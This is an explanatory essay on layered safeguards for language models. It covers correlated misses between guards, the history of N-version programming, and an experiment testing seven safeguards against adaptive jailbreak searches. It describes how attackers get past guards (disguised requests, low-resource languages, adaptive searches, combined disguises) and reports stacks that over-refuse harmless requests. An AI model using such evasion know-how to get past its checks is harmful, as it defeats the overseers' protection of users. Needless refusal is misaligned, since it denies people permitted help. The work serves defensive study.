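# Making AI safeguard layers fail on different attacks: the design choices and the evidence for them

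## Safeguard layers and why their failures coincide

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. The training is imperfect, and people keep finding ways to reword a forbidden request so that the model answers it (a "jailbreak"). Developers therefore put further checks around the model, and a harmful request has to get past every one of them to get a harmful answer to the user.

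The argument for stacking checks like this is that their failure rates multiply. If two checks each let through a tenth of harmful requests, together they should let through a hundredth, but only if their failures are independent. If both fail on exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing. Real stacks are somewhere in between, depending partly on how developers design them.

### One request through a typical stack

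Someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon might disguise the request as homework. An input check reads the prompt first. This is often a text classifier, a separate model that scores text for harm. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses without running the protected model, the one the safeguards surround. If the homework framing keeps the score low, the prompt reaches the protected model, whose trained refusals act as the second layer.

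If those fail too and the model starts to answer, the next layer is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal state as it works. Because the model produces these activations anyway, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the extra information as requiring almost no extra computation. Finally, an output check reads the answer, sometimes together with the prompt. If its score is also low, the user receives the answer.

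Each of these safeguards is a layer, and a layer separate from the model's own refusals is a guard. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the protected model's run. Another survey, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), counts the model's safety training as a kind of defence, along with safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing text that steers the model's behaviour). Whether guards fail together probably depends more on how they reach their verdicts than on when they act. Some guards match fixed patterns, some are trained classifiers or statistical thresholds, and some are full language models that read the exchange and judge it.

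Production systems mix these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse, and OpenAI had already added activation classifiers for the preceding model, GPT-5.6. (Offline detection may get an account closed, but it comes too late to stop the answer, so it is not a guard in the sense used here.)

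### Misses, false refusals and the veto rule

A miss is a harmful attempt that one layer lets through. The joint bypass rate is the share of harmful attempts that get past every layer, and it is the figure that matters for harm. Developers often publish narrower figures. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without its production classifiers, and says they measure only one layer of the stack. It also reports a gain in the model layer: Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with that gain, the joint bypass rate could be almost anything between zero and 8.5%.

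Most stacks use a veto rule, refusing a request if any one layer blocks it, though developers can also let guards vote or pool their scores. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, points out that under a veto rule a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it, while a single mistaken layer is enough to turn away a harmless one (a false refusal). Adding a layer that only blocks can therefore never raise the joint bypass rate or lower the false refusal rate.

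Suppose two guards each block 1% of harmless requests. Together they block 1% if they block the same requests, and 2% if they block different ones. A design that makes the guards' verdicts differ on harmless requests as well as harmful ones will therefore block more harmful requests, but also refuse more harmless ones.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers on the same set of harmful inputs, and let φ be the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if they coincide completely. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, build their analysis on an identity that ties these to the joint bypass rate:

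joint bypass = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The formula for the joint bypass rate follows exactly from scoring each input 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that blocks it. The joint bypass rate is the average of the product of the two layers' scores, which equals the product of their separate averages (p₁·p₂) plus their covariance. The covariance is φ times the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no score with average p is √(p(1−p)).

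For two layers that each miss 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root comes to 9%, which gives the following:

| φ | Joint bypass rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The values in the middle of the table are realistic. Yang tested language-model judges on 560 actions by AI agents that the judges should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, which gives a φ of about 0.43.

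The second layer still helps when its failures correlate with the first layer's. At φ = 0.4, it catches more than half of what the first layer misses and cuts the bypass rate from 10% to 4.6%, though the correlation prevents the tenfold reduction that the developer may have been counting on. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second layer reduces the bypass rate by p₁ times the chance that it blocks a request the first has missed, so it helps unless it blocks none of those requests.

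The identity applies to two layers that receive the same input, but some layers alter the prompt before the next one receives it. Also, φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. When p₁ < p₂, its maximum is √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))), so a small φ may not be negligible.

Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the wild on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with and without Meta's Llama Guard classifier as an input check. The model alone gave a harmful answer to 7.8% of the prompts, and the guard let through 56.3%. If the two had failed independently, 4.4% of prompts would have beaten both, but the measured figure was 6.2%. The guard stopped 44% of all the prompts but only about a fifth of those the model would have answered harmfully. The identity gives a φ of only roughly 0.14 here, but φ cannot exceed 0.26 with miss rates this far apart, so the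 overlap is about half the largest possible.

### Why the same requests get through

Some harmful requests are hard for any kind of guard to recognise, and this alone makes layers fail together even when separate teams built them independently. Wang and colleagues also tested 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Llama Guard, used as an input check, let through 95.2% of them. GradSafe, which instead compares the model's internal gradients with a reference pattern for unsafe prompts, let through 91.7%. At least 87% of the prompts must therefore have passed both checks. Little harm resulted, because the protected model itself gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the prompts.

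Whether to attribute that to difficulty or to a shared gap in training data is partly a matter of labels. The second source of coincident failure is that guards are often related. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists the origins of four public guard models that it uses for comparison. Two belong to Meta's Llama family, one derives from Mistral and one from Google's Gemma. A developer who stacked the two Llama guards would have two products with much the same origins.

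Research outside safety suggests that models with shared ancestry tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more often on their wrong answers when they share a developer, an architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agree more on their errors, so guards may not fail more independently as they improve. Models from different developers can make similar errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause. Neither paper tested guards, and forecasting an event is a different task from spotting a disguised request. The results therefore make shared ancestry a plausible cause of shared misses, but they don't measure its effect on guards.

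Layers in one stack also share the model they protect. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that when an input steers the model away from its usual refusal in the first few words of its reply, the same shift may mislead a probe that reads the model's internal state and a filter that relies on the model's word probabilities.

Attackers also have good reason to look for whatever the layers share. If all the guards depend on one property of the text, an attacker who learns to disguise that property can get past all of them with no more effort than getting past one.

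### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is a list of harmful prompts written in advance, which stays the same whatever the safeguards do. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and can do this without inside access. The outside attackers that Xu and colleagues describe have only the ordinary interface, where they watch which prompts are refused and revise their attack.

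Results can differ greatly between fixed prompt sets and adaptive attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that flags improbable strings of text. It blocked all 100 prompts that carried a nonsense suffix, but none of the 100 that an automated search had composed from fluent sentences. Wang and colleagues tested a guard called GuardReasoner, which checked outputs. The rate of harmful answers was 10.7% on a fixed set of 600 multi-turn prompts, but 95% against X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attacker that adjusts as it goes. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so adaptiveness does not explain the whole gap. Still, a φ or joint bypass rate from a fixed set describes only that set, and a determined attacker can use prompts outside it.

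Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of n attempts, which is a demanding standard. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of beating the stack, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is 4.6%, the rate for two layers with φ at 0.4, the attacker's overall chance rises to 61%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than either figure.

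### What counts as an improvement

A low φ should not be the goal, because a nearly useless guard can have one. For example, a guard that blocked a random tenth of all requests would have a φ of zero with every other layer. A guard that never fires has no meaningful φ. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that one such filter in their stack "cannot be diverse from anything".

Yang gives less extreme cases. A layer of pattern-matching rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a test set about cloud systems, which its rules did not cover, and a cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% across all the test sets. If that cruder list were placed behind a guard that misses 10%, the pair would still let through 8.6%, even if their misses were fully independent. Replacing the list with a second guard that misses 10% would lower the figure to 4.6%, even though the two guards' misses were correlated with a φ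 of 0.4.

Developers and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to get competence and difference together:

- They can combine guards that work by different mechanisms or learned from different data, such as pattern-matching rules beside a language-model judge.
- They can pair an activation probe with a text classifier, so that one guard reads the model's internal state and the other reads the words.
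- They can use guards as capable as the protected model, which leaves an attacker fewer disguises that the model can decode and the guard cannot.
- They can give a uniform refusal, the same visible message whichever layer blocked the request, to deny the attacker a clue.
- They can pick guards at random or change them over time, so that a jailbreak which worked yesterday may meet a different guard today.
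- They can train each layer on the harmful requests that the other layers missed.
- They can replace the veto with another way of combining verdicts, usually to win back some of the false refusals.

The evidence for each of these should show whether the joint bypass rate fell, which attacker it was tested against, what it was compared with, and what the drawbacks were.

Published results can easily omit the comparison needed to show whether combining different safeguards helps. Anthropic reports that the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of text classifiers on inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The pair also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Because the comparison is with an unguarded model, it is evidence that guards work, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came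 from the two classifiers failing on different attacks. Measuring that would require comparing the pair with a single better guard, or with two near-copies of the same guard, with similar refusal rates and computation. Another practical concern, which neither the refusal figure nor the computation figure measures, is whether anyone can tell afterwards which layer refused a legitimate user and why.

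## Independently written programs that failed together

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers proposed N-version programming to make software reliable enough for aircraft and nuclear plants. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run on the same inputs, and the system takes the majority answer. The researchers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, whereas copies of a single program would all contain the same bugs.

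Some systems do not use voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a plant protection system with two separate channels, either of which can order a shutdown. As with the veto rule for guards, the system fails only if both channels miss the same emergency.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each, so that the tests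 would not remove the same bugs from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

The versions were individually reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by comparing the expected and observed totals. The observed total was about 100 standard deviations too high, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

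In their published counts, the average version failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the average pair failed together on about 13. If a system failed only when both versions did, adding the second version would still cut failures about fiftyfold, compared with nearly two-thousandfold if the versions had failed independently.

Some pairs of versions shared far more failures than others, which the averages don't show. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. Independence predicts about two shared failures, but there were 325. The miss correlation φ for this pair is only about 0.22, so even a modest correlation can greatly increase the number of shared failures when failures are rare. Version 24 failed 260 times but never on the same input as any of the nine Virginia versions (independence predicts about one shared failure).

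Some of the shared failures happened because programmers made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Another repeated mistake caused few shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Each of their versions failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but the mistake made versions fail together on only eight inputs.

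### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

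Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults does not test independence, because what matters is whether the programs fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their data came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Their versions also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Researchers in a later NASA-led experiment, including John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence after testing 20 versions from four universities.

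This is Knight and Leveson's side of the dispute, but their central reply seems right. A claim that better methods make failures independent has to be supported by a measurement of coincident failures, and they say the UCLA group had not published one.

Diverse versions can still improve reliability when their failures are not independent. Littlewood and colleagues note that three-version systems built from the Knight and Leveson programs, using a majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios did worse than some single programs. They also describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues with professional programmers, in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. Nobody had shown whether spending the same money on one version would have improved reliability as much. Boeing decided against diverse software for its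 777 partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps guard against errors in the requirements.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that requires no contact between the teams: some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two versions come at random from this population, then on any one input they fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system receives gives

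P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so the first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes versions fail together more often than independence predicts, averaged over the pairs that teams might produce. (A particular pair can do better.)

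Suppose that half the inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and half are hard, with θ = 0.19. Each version fails 10% of the time, so independence predicts that two will fail together 1% of the time. The actual figure is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is 1.81%. It is higher because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. Once the first version has failed, there is a 95% chance that the input is hard, and the second version's chance of failing rises from 10% to 18.1%.

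The shortfall grows as versions are added. With five versions and a veto rule, the same inputs give a joint failure rate of 0.012%, about 12 times the rate expected if the versions failed independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's majority-vote example, which has much rarer failures, getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

Difficulty in this model depends on who writes the programs and how, as well as on the input. A gap in knowledge that all the teams share, such as a piece of geometry that few programmers know, therefore raises θ just as a problem that is hard for everyone does. Yang and, in separate work, Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for similar effects in guards for language models.

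### Two development methods instead of one

If difficulty depends on the method, then changing the method can change which inputs are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, for example with different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

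P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa. Each version still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that both fail on any given input is 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%, which is less than a fifth of the 1% that independence would give.

The product θA·θB can never exceed the average of θA² and θB², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than all-A and all-B pairs do on average. This is the theoretical case for forcing diversity rather than hoping it arises by itself. A mixed pair can still do worse than two versions built by the better method if the other method is bad enough. The model also doesn't show which methods have opposite weaknesses, so someone has to find that out by testing.

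### Diversity in security

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same formula to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer system for signs of attack. They distinguish forced diversity from what they call tailored diversity, where the designer knows roughly what each detector misses and picks another that is strong there. One consequence is that the two best detectors may not make the best pair. Suppose that attacks are an equal mix of two types, and that misses are independent within each type:

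| Detector | Misses, type 1 | Misses, type 2 | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| B | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 4% | 12% |

A and B are the best two individually, but both are weak on type 2 attacks, and together they miss 1.16% of all attacks. A and C together miss 0.48%, although C is the worst of the three. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to publish detection rates by type of attack, because a designer needs those rates to choose a pair and an overall average hides them.

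*An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), by Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, explored how much detection improves when a defender combines different antivirus products. *Diversity for Security* (2011), a follow-up by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports that the earlier study tested the signature engines of 32 products on 1,599 malware samples, which decoy machines had collected over 178 days. The analysis suggested that combining engines significantly improved detection. This is better evidence than the results from student programs, because the products and the malware were both real. But a gain over a single engine does not show that the engines failed independently, or that the extra false alarms were worth it.

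The samples were also a fixed collection, which is where the analogy with attacks on AI safeguards is weakest. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for radar echoes. Littlewood and Strigini defend using probability in security because defenders are uncertain what attackers will do, but they acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks and that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it.

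In the example with easy and hard inputs, an attacker who learns to send only hard ones raises the joint failure rate from 1.81% to 3.61%. The correlation between the two versions' failures (φ) falls to zero, because all the inputs are now equally hard. A defender who watched only φ would think the system had improved.

Pairs of detectors with complementary weaknesses are less affected when attackers change tactics. If attackers switch entirely to type 2, detectors A and B together miss 2.24% of attacks, nearly twice as many as before, while the miss rate for A and C rises from 0.48% to only 0.56%. But attackers can go beyond the types a designer has listed, and may be able to combine two disguises in one input so that each detector faces the one it handles badly. Protection against such an attacker depends on the largest value of θA(x)·θB(x) they can find, and the average over a test set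 gives only a lower limit on that value.

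## Seven different safeguards around one open model

The antivirus study tested its products on malware that didn't change. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a similar comparison of seven safeguards for language models, using attacks that adapt to the safeguard being tested. The safeguards use five different methods. Two of the methods are each used by two safeguards, so that the researchers could check whether similar safeguards fail together more often than dissimilar ones. Yang found only one previous measurement of correlated failures within a stack of safeguards, which was an earlier version of this study.

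### The layers, the models and the attacks

The seven layers are:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing strings of text that a language model rates as improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for odd text with a simple statistic and no neural network
- an early probe, which reads the protected model's internal state near the start of the network
- a middle probe, which does the same about halfway through
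- Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's text classifier, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- a refusal-priming prompt, which is extra text in the model's instructions that makes refusals more likely
- a perturbation layer, which makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them, and returns a refusal or an answer depending on which is in the majority

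The perturbation layer relies on the idea that a jailbreak depends on its exact wording, so small changes should break it. This layer and the priming prompt change what the model receives without judging whether the request is harmful, so any refusal has to come from the model. The two filters and the two probes block prompts themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold for each so that it would block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

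In the main experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed put the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is about the same size and age but refuses far more readily. The test requests come from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests ("behaviours") and 100 harmless counterparts.

The attacks are two automated searches for prompts that work, and both adapt to the defence as they go. They generate new prompts in different ways, and for a typical request the longer search tried 720 candidates and the shorter one 24. Each search ran three times against every layer, giving 300 attempts per layer. A separate language model graded the answers for harm.

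### What each layer stopped

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on Vicuna with one layer at a time. Every row also includes the effect of Vicuna's own refusals.

| Layer | Long search succeeds | Short search succeeds | Harmless counterparts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
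| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation layer | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven layers made no measurable difference against the long search. The perturbation layer helped a little, and Llama Guard helped a lot.

But Llama Guard did much worse against the short search, which got 19% of its attempts through with a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that Llama Guard recognised the long search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the short search rewrote the requests so that they looked harmless. They add that the guard is still useful, because 81% of the short search's attempts failed against it. However, 78% failed against Vicuna with no guard at all. (This comparison may be a little unfair to the guard. Searches against a layer started from the prompts that the search on unprotected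 Vicuna had ended with, so they had longer to find something.)

The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the long search but cut the short search's success rate from 22% to 7%, the lowest rate for any layer. A developer who tested only with the long search would keep Llama Guard and drop the priming prompt, while one who tested only with the short search might do the reverse. The two layers look like the complementary pairs Littlewood and Strigini had in mind for intrusion detectors, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test them together. The priming prompt also has a significant drawback, since with it Vicuna refuses 39% of the harmless counterparts.

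The middle probe shows how much a fixed test set can overstate a layer's protection. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 prompts that the long search produced. Even the highest-scoring of these prompts was well below the blocking threshold.

The early probe detected topics more than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how well each probe separated two groups of text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The early probe scored 0.643 at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but 0.866 at separating two collections of harmless text. The middle probe scored 0.933 on harm, but with its threshold set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts in the benchmark. The researchers trained both probes themselves, so these results are weak evidence about the probes in commercial products.

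The perturbation layer helped on Vicuna but perhaps not on Llama-2. On identical prompts, it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%. On Llama-2, the long search succeeded 50% of the time against the perturbation layer and 15% of the time against the unprotected model, so the layer at first appeared to make the model much more vulnerable.

Most of that difference came from the prompts. The search against the perturbation layer had found stronger ones, of which 42% also worked on unprotected Llama-2 and 53% worked with the layer in place. The remaining difference could be chance. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest one way the layer could cause harm. If a model's refusals also depend on exact wording, changing characters may break the refusal instead of the jailbreak, and the majority vote will then return a harmful answer. Other defences have backfired too. *Breaking the Assumptions*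 (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, found that single-turn attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of defence and model.

### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions about layers that fail together:

- **Same request:** can an attacker get the same harmful request past each layer, using a different prompt for each if necessary?
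- **Same prompt:** does one prompt get past both layers?
- **Whole stack:** how often does an attacker succeed against all the layers at once?

Two layers can be vulnerable to the same request without being vulnerable to the same prompt. For example, one wording of a request for a phishing email might get past the likelihood filter, and another might get past Llama Guard. A stack of the two is still safe from that request unless a single prompt gets past both. The identity for the joint bypass rate applies to whether the same prompt gets past each layer. A user's actual protection depends on whether an attacker can get past the whole stack, because a real attacker faces all the layers together.

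### Two attacks on an unprotected model

Separate attacks on two layers might succeed on many of the same requests, with φ around 0.6, even if the layers share no serious weakness. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the same correlation might appear with no layers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the long search three times on unprotected Vicuna, with new random choices each time, and compared the runs as though each were an attack on a different layer. The three comparisons gave φ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests would both succeed on 55% of them if the runs were independent, but on about 67% with φ at 0.62.

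Fifteen of the 21 pairs of layers do not include Llama Guard. Their φ values ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, with five above the control value of 0.620 and ten below. The highest value came from the two probes, which read the same network and were trained on the same data. It exceeded the control by only 0.026, well within the noise, since the three control values themselves differ by up to 0.094. No pair of layers therefore failed together detectably more than two attacks on the unprotected model did.

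The short search gave the same verdict at a lower level. Its control value was 0.296, and the highest pair exceeded that by 0.030.

The experiment found no shared weakness beyond what would appear with no layers present, but 0.62 is too far from zero to call the layers independent. The result was also partly inevitable. An experiment can reveal a blind spot shared by two layers only if those layers stop some other attacks, and five of the six layers in these 15 pairs made no measurable difference to the long search. Attacking two layers that stop nothing is in effect attacking plain Vicuna twice, which repeats the control.

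The six pairs that include Llama Guard had φ values between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are weak evidence that Llama Guard differs from the other safeguards in the stack, because it missed so few of the long search's prompts that there was little to correlate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated how much of the association between layers comes from some requests being easier than others. They measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on unprotected Vicuna, then recalculated the correlations between layers after controlling for it. The average φ across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. The share is 83% under a statistical model that gives each request its own difficulty.

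Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software. The 71% figure may be too low, because three runs on the unprotected model give only a crude measure of difficulty, and some of the remaining correlation could come from difficulty that this measure missed. The figure was lower in other settings, at 48% for the short search and 34% on Llama-2.

The earlier version of the study, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (2026), had no such control. In it, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues reported φ values from 0.30 to 0.75 for the 15 pairs. They found that difficulty explained most of the association, but still argued that safeguards fail together because of the model they all protect, so adding more kinds of safeguard cannot remove the dependence. In the later version, Alotaibi and Ahmed say their measurements neither support that explanation nor rule it out. Testing it would require changing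 the protected model's safety training while keeping the layers fixed.

They also disclose that an earlier version used the same random choices in searches against different layers. When neither layer affects the search, the two searches take the same steps, so their results match for reasons unrelated to the layers.

### The same prompt at every layer

To compare the layers on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight long searches, one against each of the seven layers and one against unprotected Vicuna. They then ran all 800 prompts through every layer.

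The φ values now ranged from 0.016 to 1.000. The highest was between the likelihood filter and the early probe. These two safeguards have almost nothing in common, but neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both left Vicuna's answers unchanged and their failures matched. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30, and Llama Guard 786.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also running the shared prompts through the unprotected model and comparing each layer with it. On Llama-2, this comparison showed that ranking the middle probe and the token-anomaly filter by how many prompts they block would put them in the wrong order. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its failures correlated with the unprotected model's at 0.965, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed without it. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its correlation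 with the unprotected model was 0.520, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

The shared prompts also show how little the attacker had to adapt. Excluding Llama Guard, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the layer the search had targeted and 69.5% of the time against the other layers. This part of the study ran each search only once, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the layers were almost no obstacle to the search, so the similar rates don't necessarily show that the defences share a weakness, even though researchers often interpret such results that way.

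### Attacking the assembled stack

Before attacking a whole stack, a developer might try to predict the result from separate tests by counting the requests that got past every layer in its own test. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with direct attacks on six stacks around Vicuna. Here is how often the attacks succeeded:

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer | Measured |
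|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle probe and early probe | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation layer | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six layers, without Llama Guard | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for its best single layer, the perturbation layer. But the rate predicted from testing each layer separately was 47.3%, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected improvement. For the full stack, the measured rate, the predicted rate and the best single layer's rate are too close to tell apart, because Llama Guard stops nearly everything and leaves little for the other layers to stop.

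Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the assembled layers. Their control suggests a simpler explanation, at least for the pairs. The prediction counts a request as reachable only if separate searches against both layers succeeded, whereas an attacker on the real stack needs only one successful search. Because success depends partly on luck, two runs on unprotected Vicuna both succeed on only about 67% of requests, although each succeeds on 74%. In the first three pairs in the table, neither layer hinders the long search much on its own. The predicted rates for these pairs are 65% to 67% and the measured rates are 72% to 76%, close to the 67% and 74% found without any layers.

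The error grows with the number of layers. If a search reaches a given request nine times out of ten, six separate searches will all reach it only 53% of the time. Someone who tests six useless layers separately and combines the results this way will therefore find protection that doesn't exist. Alotaibi and Ahmed's practical advice to attack the assembled stack holds under either explanation. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) also evaluates combinations directly, after choosing preferred defences for each stage.

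Attacking the assembled stack directly can also give misleading results. In the earlier version of the study, separate tests predicted that 19% of requests would get past the same six kinds of layer, but the search on the assembled stack found no prompt that worked for any request. In the later version, the search succeeded for 57% of requests. The earlier stack had a stricter token-anomaly filter, because the researchers had set its threshold on the benchmark's own harmless requests. Still, a developer who saw only the earlier result could have concluded that six weak layers add up to a very strong stack.

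### Refusals that no single layer causes

Unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 harmless counterparts. If the full stack refused only the requests that at least one of its seven layers refused when tested separately, its false refusal rate would be 60%. The measured rate was 83%.

The 60% prediction accounts for overlap between the layers, which tended to refuse the same harmless requests. If they had refused independently, 81% of requests would have been refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused more than that, including every request that any layer had refused alone and 23 that none of them had.

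These extra refusals can happen because some of the layers change what the model does. For example, with the priming prompt alone, the model might be more cautious about a harmless question on how a poison works but still answer it. With the perturbation layer alone, the model might get a few garbled copies of the question and answer most of them. With both layers, the more cautious model may refuse most of the garbled copies, and the majority vote then returns a refusal. Counting each layer's separate refusals cannot predict this, because the separate tests never gave garbled questions to a model with the priming prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes may also behave differently when another layer has already altered the model's processing.

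*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, by Long, Wang and colleagues, studies models that take images as well as text and describes two ways a defence can work. The defence can help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can make the model refuse more requests of both kinds. On Vicuna, the refusal-priming prompt looks much more like the second, at least against the long search, where it raised false refusals from 8% to 39% without reducing successful attacks.

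The seven-layer stack did even worse on a second set of 400 harmless requests, taken from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. It refused 398 of them, or 99.5%. Separate tests had predicted 90%. These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because JailbreakBench's harmless requests are deliberate counterparts to harmful ones and OR-Bench is designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Even unprotected Vicuna refused 16% of the OR-Bench requests.

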